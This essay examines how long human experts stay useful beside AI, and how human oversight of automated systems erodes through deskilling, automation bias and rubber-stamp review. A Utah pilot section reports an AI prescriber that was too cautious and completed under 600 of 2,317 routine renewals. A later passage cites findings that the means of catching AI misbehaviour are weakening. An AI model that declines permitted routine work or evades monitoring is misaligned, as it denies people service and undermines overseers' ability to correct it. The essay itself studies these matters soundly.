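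Openness alone doesn't seem to protect the human role. The atmosphere is neither bounded nor fully observed, yet software caught up with forecasters working with models at predicting rain and overtook them at predicting hurricane tracks. Like chess, weather forecasting has a huge record of past cases and a quick, undisputed score for each new attempt, both of which help developers train and correct machines.

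If machines overtake human-machine teams because they can learn from quick, clear scores, teams could stay ahead much longer in work where nobody can say for years whether a decision was good, such as choosing a company's strategy. But without scores, nobody could measure how long the teams stayed ahead. Machines should improve fastest in fields with good records, so teams in those fields may keep their lead for less time than average.

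Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, but the newsletter Second Thoughts suggests this may be because people are bad at chess, not because computers are extraordinarily good at it. People have had little practice at calculating moves compared with reading faces or handling loose objects. If this is right, machines should take longer to surpass people at tasks people do well, and people should remain useful for longer afterwards. Tesla's and Boeing's trouble with flexible and misplaced parts is consistent with that.

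Chess can also support a more optimistic view that doesn't require people to outperform AI. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* predicts that if other professions follow chess, the doctors, lawyers and engineers of 2050 will be much better than today's because they will work with AI throughout. Chess players did improve by studying with engines. But they still have careers because spectators want to watch people play one another without help. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis has no similar reason to prefer a human doctor.

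### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with forecasts of rapid upheaval for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the *diffusion* of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades even if methods improve quickly, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They point to electric motors, which brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the whole layout around them. That took about 40 years.

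Their argument is compatible with Gwern's, since a person can stop improving a machine's results in 2026 and still hold the job in 2040. American radiology fits their view because hospitals went on hiring radiologists after AI became good at mammograms. So does the National Hurricane Center, which hasn't simply issued the output of the most accurate track model. The older mammography software fits less well. It didn't improve accuracy, but it spread to most American screening within a decade once Medicare paid more for it, so payment rules can speed up adoption as well as slow it down.

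Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in some tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance limits accuracy, and trained people are already near that limit. If they are right, machines can't do much better than trained people at these tasks, and a plateau close to expert level would be permanent. The formula for combining two estimates implies that a person could then remain useful only by making different errors from the machine's, which is hard when most of the remaining error comes from chance.

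### How long machines take to cross the human range

The team phase begins only after a machine has progressed from beginner to expert level, which can also take a long time. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that this took more than 30 years in English draughts, around 50 in chess, more than 30 in Go and about 20 in StarCraft, though the StarCraft figure covers only the time to reach a high professional level.

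Progress was much faster in image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a program gets an image right if the correct category is among its five guesses. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one. Those three years came just after deep learning became the dominant method in the field.

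These figures don't support a standard crossing time, just as the table doesn't support a standard team phase. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* covers mostly board and video games, plus one medical task, detecting eye damage from diabetes. The starting dates are often vague. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates beginner-level play only to sometime before 1987. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up project, was meant to answer the same question for more fields but changed course, partly because researchers test some programs only against experts, which leaves no beginner scores to show when those programs entered the human range.

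AI's progress in mathematics has recently been closer to ImageNet's pace. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and three of the solutions took three days in all. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that in 2025, experimental systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, working from the ordinary text.

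*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Five months later, a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

### The human share in the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 and credited it jointly to himself and Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent checks confirmed it.

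*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that had worked on a simplified "toy" problem, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. In the one example he gives out of tens, the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain as long as the square root of the size of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

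By this account, the human contribution came mostly early on, in choosing a direction. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that this guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right, but nobody has published an attempt by Claude on its own, so the size of the human contribution is unknown. The only detailed account also comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

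In other recent work, people have done much less. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results show that AI can produce new mathematics without step-by-step guidance from an expert. They addressed different problems from Alpöge's, so they don't prove that Claude could have managed without him.

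People still have a good deal to do after the proof, since a computer can certify 17 million lines that nobody understands. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has begun writing a readable version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft, reduces the proof to 13 statements it doesn't yet prove in full. Rubinstein wrote it with three AI systems, so people aren't doing the work of explanation alone.

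Commentators disagree about how far the result generalises. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's win, a remarkable feat that had little effect outside chess, and stresses that Lean gives mathematicians a way of checking answers that medicine and business lack. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the methods should work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky both treat testability as decisive but differ over how much important work is testable.

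### Elliptic curves and a method from 2006

The study of elliptic curves, another field of mathematics, has a clearer record because its results are numbers. An *elliptic curve* is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its *rank* is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which x and y are fractions. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, so they search for curves of higher rank.

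In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28. That record stood for 18 years, until Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, then used an unreleased version of Claude to find two curves of higher rank. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists the first as *curve #273*, with a rank of at least 30, dated 20 August 2026, and the second as *curve #302*, with a rank of at least 31, dated three days later. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt, though both knew the field well.

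theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Elkies and Klagsbrun had retaken the record in October with Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist. Their curve has a rank of at least 32. This resembles experts regaining an edge, but it was not a strict reversal because AI had helped in the search.

All the new curves come from Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that AI now plays a real part in the search, but that the search depends on an object a person built two decades ago. Li has since found several other surfaces that work.

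Dujella's remark is true, but a forecaster should separate past human work from present human work. Elkies published the technique, so a machine can use it without anyone's involvement today. For jobs and oversight, the human contribution that matters is what would be lost if people stopped taking part now. Li's search for new surfaces may be an example, but nobody has measured how much it contributes by letting an AI choose the surfaces alone.

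A plateau can also end without a new method. A larger and cleverer search broke the 18-year record using the same mathematical method. Another stall may have begun since. Li estimates that he and others have checked about 10 billion billion curves, and they know of three among them with a rank of at least 32. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, half expected a new record every week after August. When records didn't come that often, he concluded that nobody has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. But by mid-November the latest record had stood for only a month, far too short a time to call it a plateau with any confidence.

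### What a forecaster should change

A forecast about experts and machines should name the task, the time allowed and the automated system used for comparison. "AI will surpass chess players" is a different forecast for one-minute games than for games with days per move. In 2012, human weather forecasters beat the main American model but did not beat the best automated blend.

A forecast should give separate dates for when the machine will match unaided experts, when a person can no longer improve on the machine's results, and when employers will change how they staff the work. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong mainly because he assumed the third would follow directly from the first.

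Forecasts should give the probability that a plateau will last, rather than assume it will continue indefinitely. With no other information, a forecaster can assume that today is a random moment in the plateau's life. If the plateau has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *kt* more is then 1/(1 + *k*). In 2014, the rank-28 record was eight years old, so this method would have given it an even chance of lasting at least eight more years and a one-in-three chance of lasting at least 16 more; it lasted another ten.

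That assumption fails when something prompts the question. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. People tend to ask whether a plateau is ending when they have seen a new method or heard a rumour, so the estimate should be higher when someone asks.

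A forecaster who knows the field can do better by estimating how often promising new methods appear and how often they work. If there is a 15% chance each year of a serious new method, and two in three such methods succeed, the plateau has a 10% chance of ending in any year. It then has a 41% chance of ending within five years and a 65% chance within ten, so a long wait and a sudden change are both plausible.

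Old forecasts and old test results deserve less weight than they usually get. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes that many participants don't update their entries, so the true consensus was probably somewhat earlier, but not 2026. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week, bettors in one market raised the chance that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old figure had been too low but the jump was too large.

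Anyone forecasting how long people will stay useful should look for a new score of the machine working alone each time a new version appears. The benefit a person added to the previous version may have disappeared, or it may have grown if the new version no longer shares the person's mistakes. If nobody has tested the new version alone, the forecast should give a wide range of dates.

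## What the cases imply for human oversight

An organisation may want a person to oversee a machine even after that person has stopped improving its results. Hurricane forecasters, for example, still issue the official track forecast, although the best model has been more accurate on average for two seasons. Whether such a role makes sense, and for how long, depends on what the overseer is there to do.

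### Five reasons to keep a person

| Function | What the person needs | Must the person be better than the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising average accuracy | A good sense of which answers to change | Yes, on the cases they change |
| Catching rare failures | The ability to recognise a failure | Yes, on the failures, but not on average |
| Holding legal responsibility | Authority, and often a licence and insurance | No |
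| Communicating decisions | An understanding of the decision and of the people it affects | No |
| Stopping the system | A warning sign, authority and a safe alternative | Not on single cases, but they must be able to tell when it isn't working |

The override formula covers only the first function. A person who catches rare failures can look useless by that measure and still be worth having if their doubts lead to a second look instead of a changed answer. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 prescriptions. Pharmacists who check 100,000 prescriptions catch half of the 100 mistakes but also question 2% of the good ones, or about 2,000. If they replaced the system's answer each time, they would spoil about 40 good answers for every one they fixed. If each doubt leads to a second look costing $20, they catch 50 dangerous mistakes at about $820 each, plus the cost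 of their own time.

Legal responsibility and communication don't depend on accuracy. Even if software makes a diagnosis that nobody could have improved on, a patient may want a doctor to explain it, and a court may want a person to hold responsible for it.

To stop a system, a person has to understand what it is doing. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff had the authority to intervene but misunderstood the fault. In trying to fix it, they removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

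### Bainbridge's argument

People need skill to catch an automated system's failures and to take over from it, but they may lose that skill if the system does the work. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants that also draws on aircraft cockpits.

Designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

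Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After years of watching a machine do this, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators are also most likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

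Operators who take over from automation need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. In experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

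The problem may also take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors will lack it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

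### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements of how much skill people lose, but a study of Polish doctors published in 2025 has some. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspicious spot on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when the doctors used AI for some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they examined without it. A decline remained after adjusting for differences between the patients.

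The doctors may have come to rely on the boxes, but the study did not assign the two periods at random, so the season or the mix of patients could also explain the drop. Two other figures suggest that something else had changed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. The number of colonoscopies had also risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

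A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
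|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for patients' characteristics where these mattered, only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Neither group was measurably better or worse after the software was removed. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

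When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring for a doctor who gives up AI, but less so for one who uses it every day and has to cope when it fails.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling either. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors got more practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

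Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with the software did better colonoscopies afterwards than those who trained without it, but it covered only six doctors. Together, these studies make deskilling in colonoscopy plausible but unproven.

### Airline pilots

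Airlines have used automation for much longer than hospitals have used AI, and a study of their pilots shows which skills fade first. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

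Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that hand-flying suffers too, after having 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more than years of experience, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. The study measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, so it could detect losses of precision too small to make flying unsafe.

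Both results fit Bainbridge's argument, which covered manual control as well as diagnosis. They also suggest that hours spent next to a machine are a poor measure of an overseer's competence. Casner and colleagues found that pilots kept their mental skills better if they stayed engaged with the flight while the automation flew.

The argument applies most strongly where a machine runs by itself for months and then fails. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice on the job. A radiologist who reads only the mammograms that software can't clear is in that position. The radiologist sees hard exams every day and few easy ones, and so may get more practice per hour at finding cancer but less at recognising what is normal.

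### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

A fully skilled overseer can still accept a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this automation bias by showing 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suspicion category supposedly chosen by AI. They deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, reports that the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the very experienced in 45.5%.

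The same figures show that the very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the machine's mistakes but also changed about a fifth of its correct answers. By the override formula, they would improve on the machine only if it was wrong in more than about 30% of cases, which is almost exactly its error rate in the experiment. For the least experienced, the threshold is about half. Accepting too many wrong answers and rejecting too many right ones are separate faults, and the same person can have both.

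The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from rejecting correct answers, because radiologists often disagree about the exact category, and a neighbouring category may lead to the same treatment. It could also understate automation bias in a clinic, because these readers saw a wrong suggestion in roughly every third case. Someone checking a good system might see one a month and be less alert.

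Warnings may not help much. The same review describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

### Rules that require a person

Laws and payment rules often keep people involved without testing whether they can catch a machine's mistakes. For instance, American public insurers require a physician to do the final reading of a scan. This guarantees that someone is responsible for the scan, but a signature doesn't prove that the physician looked carefully or could have found the machine's errors.

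Federal regulations do address skill in mammography. To stay qualified, a physician must have interpreted at least 960 mammographic exams in the previous 24 months. If software cleared two-thirds of exams, a radiologist who now reads 2,000 in two years would read about 670 and fall short. Clinics would have to give the remaining exams to fewer radiologists, or regulators would have to decide whether 670 harder exams are enough practice.

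Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

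These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers more of the overseer's functions than a rule about signatures and mentions automation bias by name. But it calls for overseers who are aware of that bias, and the chest X-ray experiment suggests that awareness isn't enough. It also sets no minimum share of the system's mistakes that an overseer must catch. An employer could train its staff, give them a stop button and comply without finding out whether they use it at the right times.

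Aviation regulators have asked for evidence before letting airlines leave one pilot alone at the controls. Some manufacturers and airlines wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study, and in 2025 the researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They were concerned that the lone pilot might fall ill, doze off or make mistakes that nobody would catch, and that the resting pilot might have to take over quickly while still groggy. Bainbridge described much the same problem in plant operators who take over without knowing what has been happening.

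The study found that the case for the safety of flying with one pilot during the cruise was incomplete, but it didn't show that the practice is dangerous. The rules put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. Better cockpits could change the conclusion. The second pilot's value here comes largely from being another person who can notice a mistake or take over, not from flying more accurately than the autopilot.

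### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying the opposite approach, in which doctors check everything an AI prescribes at first and less as it passes each stage. The state can temporarily suspend some of its rules so that companies can test AI products. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used this arrangement to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Its physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they no longer routinely review every request.

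In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop immediately. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answered the board's concern for the time being, but the purpose of the pilot is to find out whether the state can drop that safeguard.

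The state has since made some of the terms stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to reach the second stage, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

A newer pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and can't treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily, then a physician checks a weekly sample. The state's description of such pilots is stricter at the start, with two physicians approving each prescription, but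 looser later, with weekly reviews followed by monthly reviews of at least 10% of cases. Under that description, review loosens only after the AI and physicians agree at least 95% of the time, and full human review resumes after a severe adverse event.

This design separates the functions of oversight. Checking each prescription for mistakes is temporary, but a physician remains legally responsible, and their name and licence number go on every prescription. At any time, patients can ask for a doctor and the state can end a pilot.

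The early stages, however, are too small to reveal rare failures. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of treating 100 patients without one. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 90%. A later review of 10% of cases would miss nine in ten of the mistakes that nobody had reported. Utah reduces this risk mainly by limiting the AI to medicines that are unlikely to do serious harm.

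Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may go along with it, as the radiologists did, and this automation bias would raise the agreement rate. The state could avoid this by having physicians decide first. Doctors also disagree with one another, so a fixed agreement threshold means little unless we know how often they do. Early State of Utah slides on Doctronic reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

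So far the AI has taken over less work than the rules would allow. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, according to figures relayed by Nonalgorithmic. In its slides, the state described the system as generally too cautious. Erring toward caution is safer but leaves more work for people.

Utah's permission may not be enough to make AI prescription refills legal, because a state can't suspend federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene.

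### When checking is easier than doing

The best reason to think that people can still oversee a machine after it becomes more accurate than they are is that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A person can therefore reliably oversee a machine that is far better at finding such answers.

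Computer-checked proofs, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis, take this much further, because the program that checks the steps is far simpler than the AI that finds them. People need to confirm only that the checker is sound, that the proof makes no unusual assumptions, and that the statement it proves really is the Riemann hypothesis. This avoids Bainbridge's impossible task, because the overseer doesn't have to follow or reproduce the machine's reasoning.

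Part of this approach could be used in many other jobs. For example, a simple program can block any prescription that exceeds a safe dose or conflicts with a recorded allergy, however the AI arrived at it. People would decide what the program should block. They would need to know what counts as harm, but they wouldn't need to be better than the AI at prescribing.

But a machine can do most of this checking, so the argument supports a small role for people in setting and testing the rules, not a large staff of reviewers. The argument also depends on having a quick and trustworthy check. When an AI clears a mammogram, nobody can confirm that the woman is healthy without reading the image again or waiting to see whether she develops cancer. Even an easy check is useless if nobody knows when to make it, which was the problem with the ring attacks on KataGo.

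### When oversight becomes a formality

The argument that human oversight won't last combines evidence on skill, attention and incentives. As a machine improves, its overseer sees fewer mistakes, gets less practice and has more reason to trust it. Meanwhile, the employer pays for every minute of review and sees little benefit. Reviews get shorter until the overseer is approving everything, while the approval still counts legally as a safeguard.

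Human review can be too brief to provide real oversight even when the automated system isn't advanced AI. In 2023 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process. If the figure is right, even a skilled doctor could not have examined a patient's records in that time.

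Human oversight that is only a formality can be worse than none. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what those policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe. Overseers may also take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

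Better machines won't necessarily be easier to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening.

Employers can test whether their overseers catch errors. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of some bags and record how many the screeners catch. A hospital could do the same with wrong AI suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did, as long as it corrected each one before it could affect a patient. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so the planted mistakes would have to be rare and staff would need to know that some mistakes are planted. It takes longer to get a reliable score from rare mistakes, but a department with many reviewers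 could pool its results. If the reviewers miss most of the planted mistakes, the hospital should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, even if it still needs their signatures.
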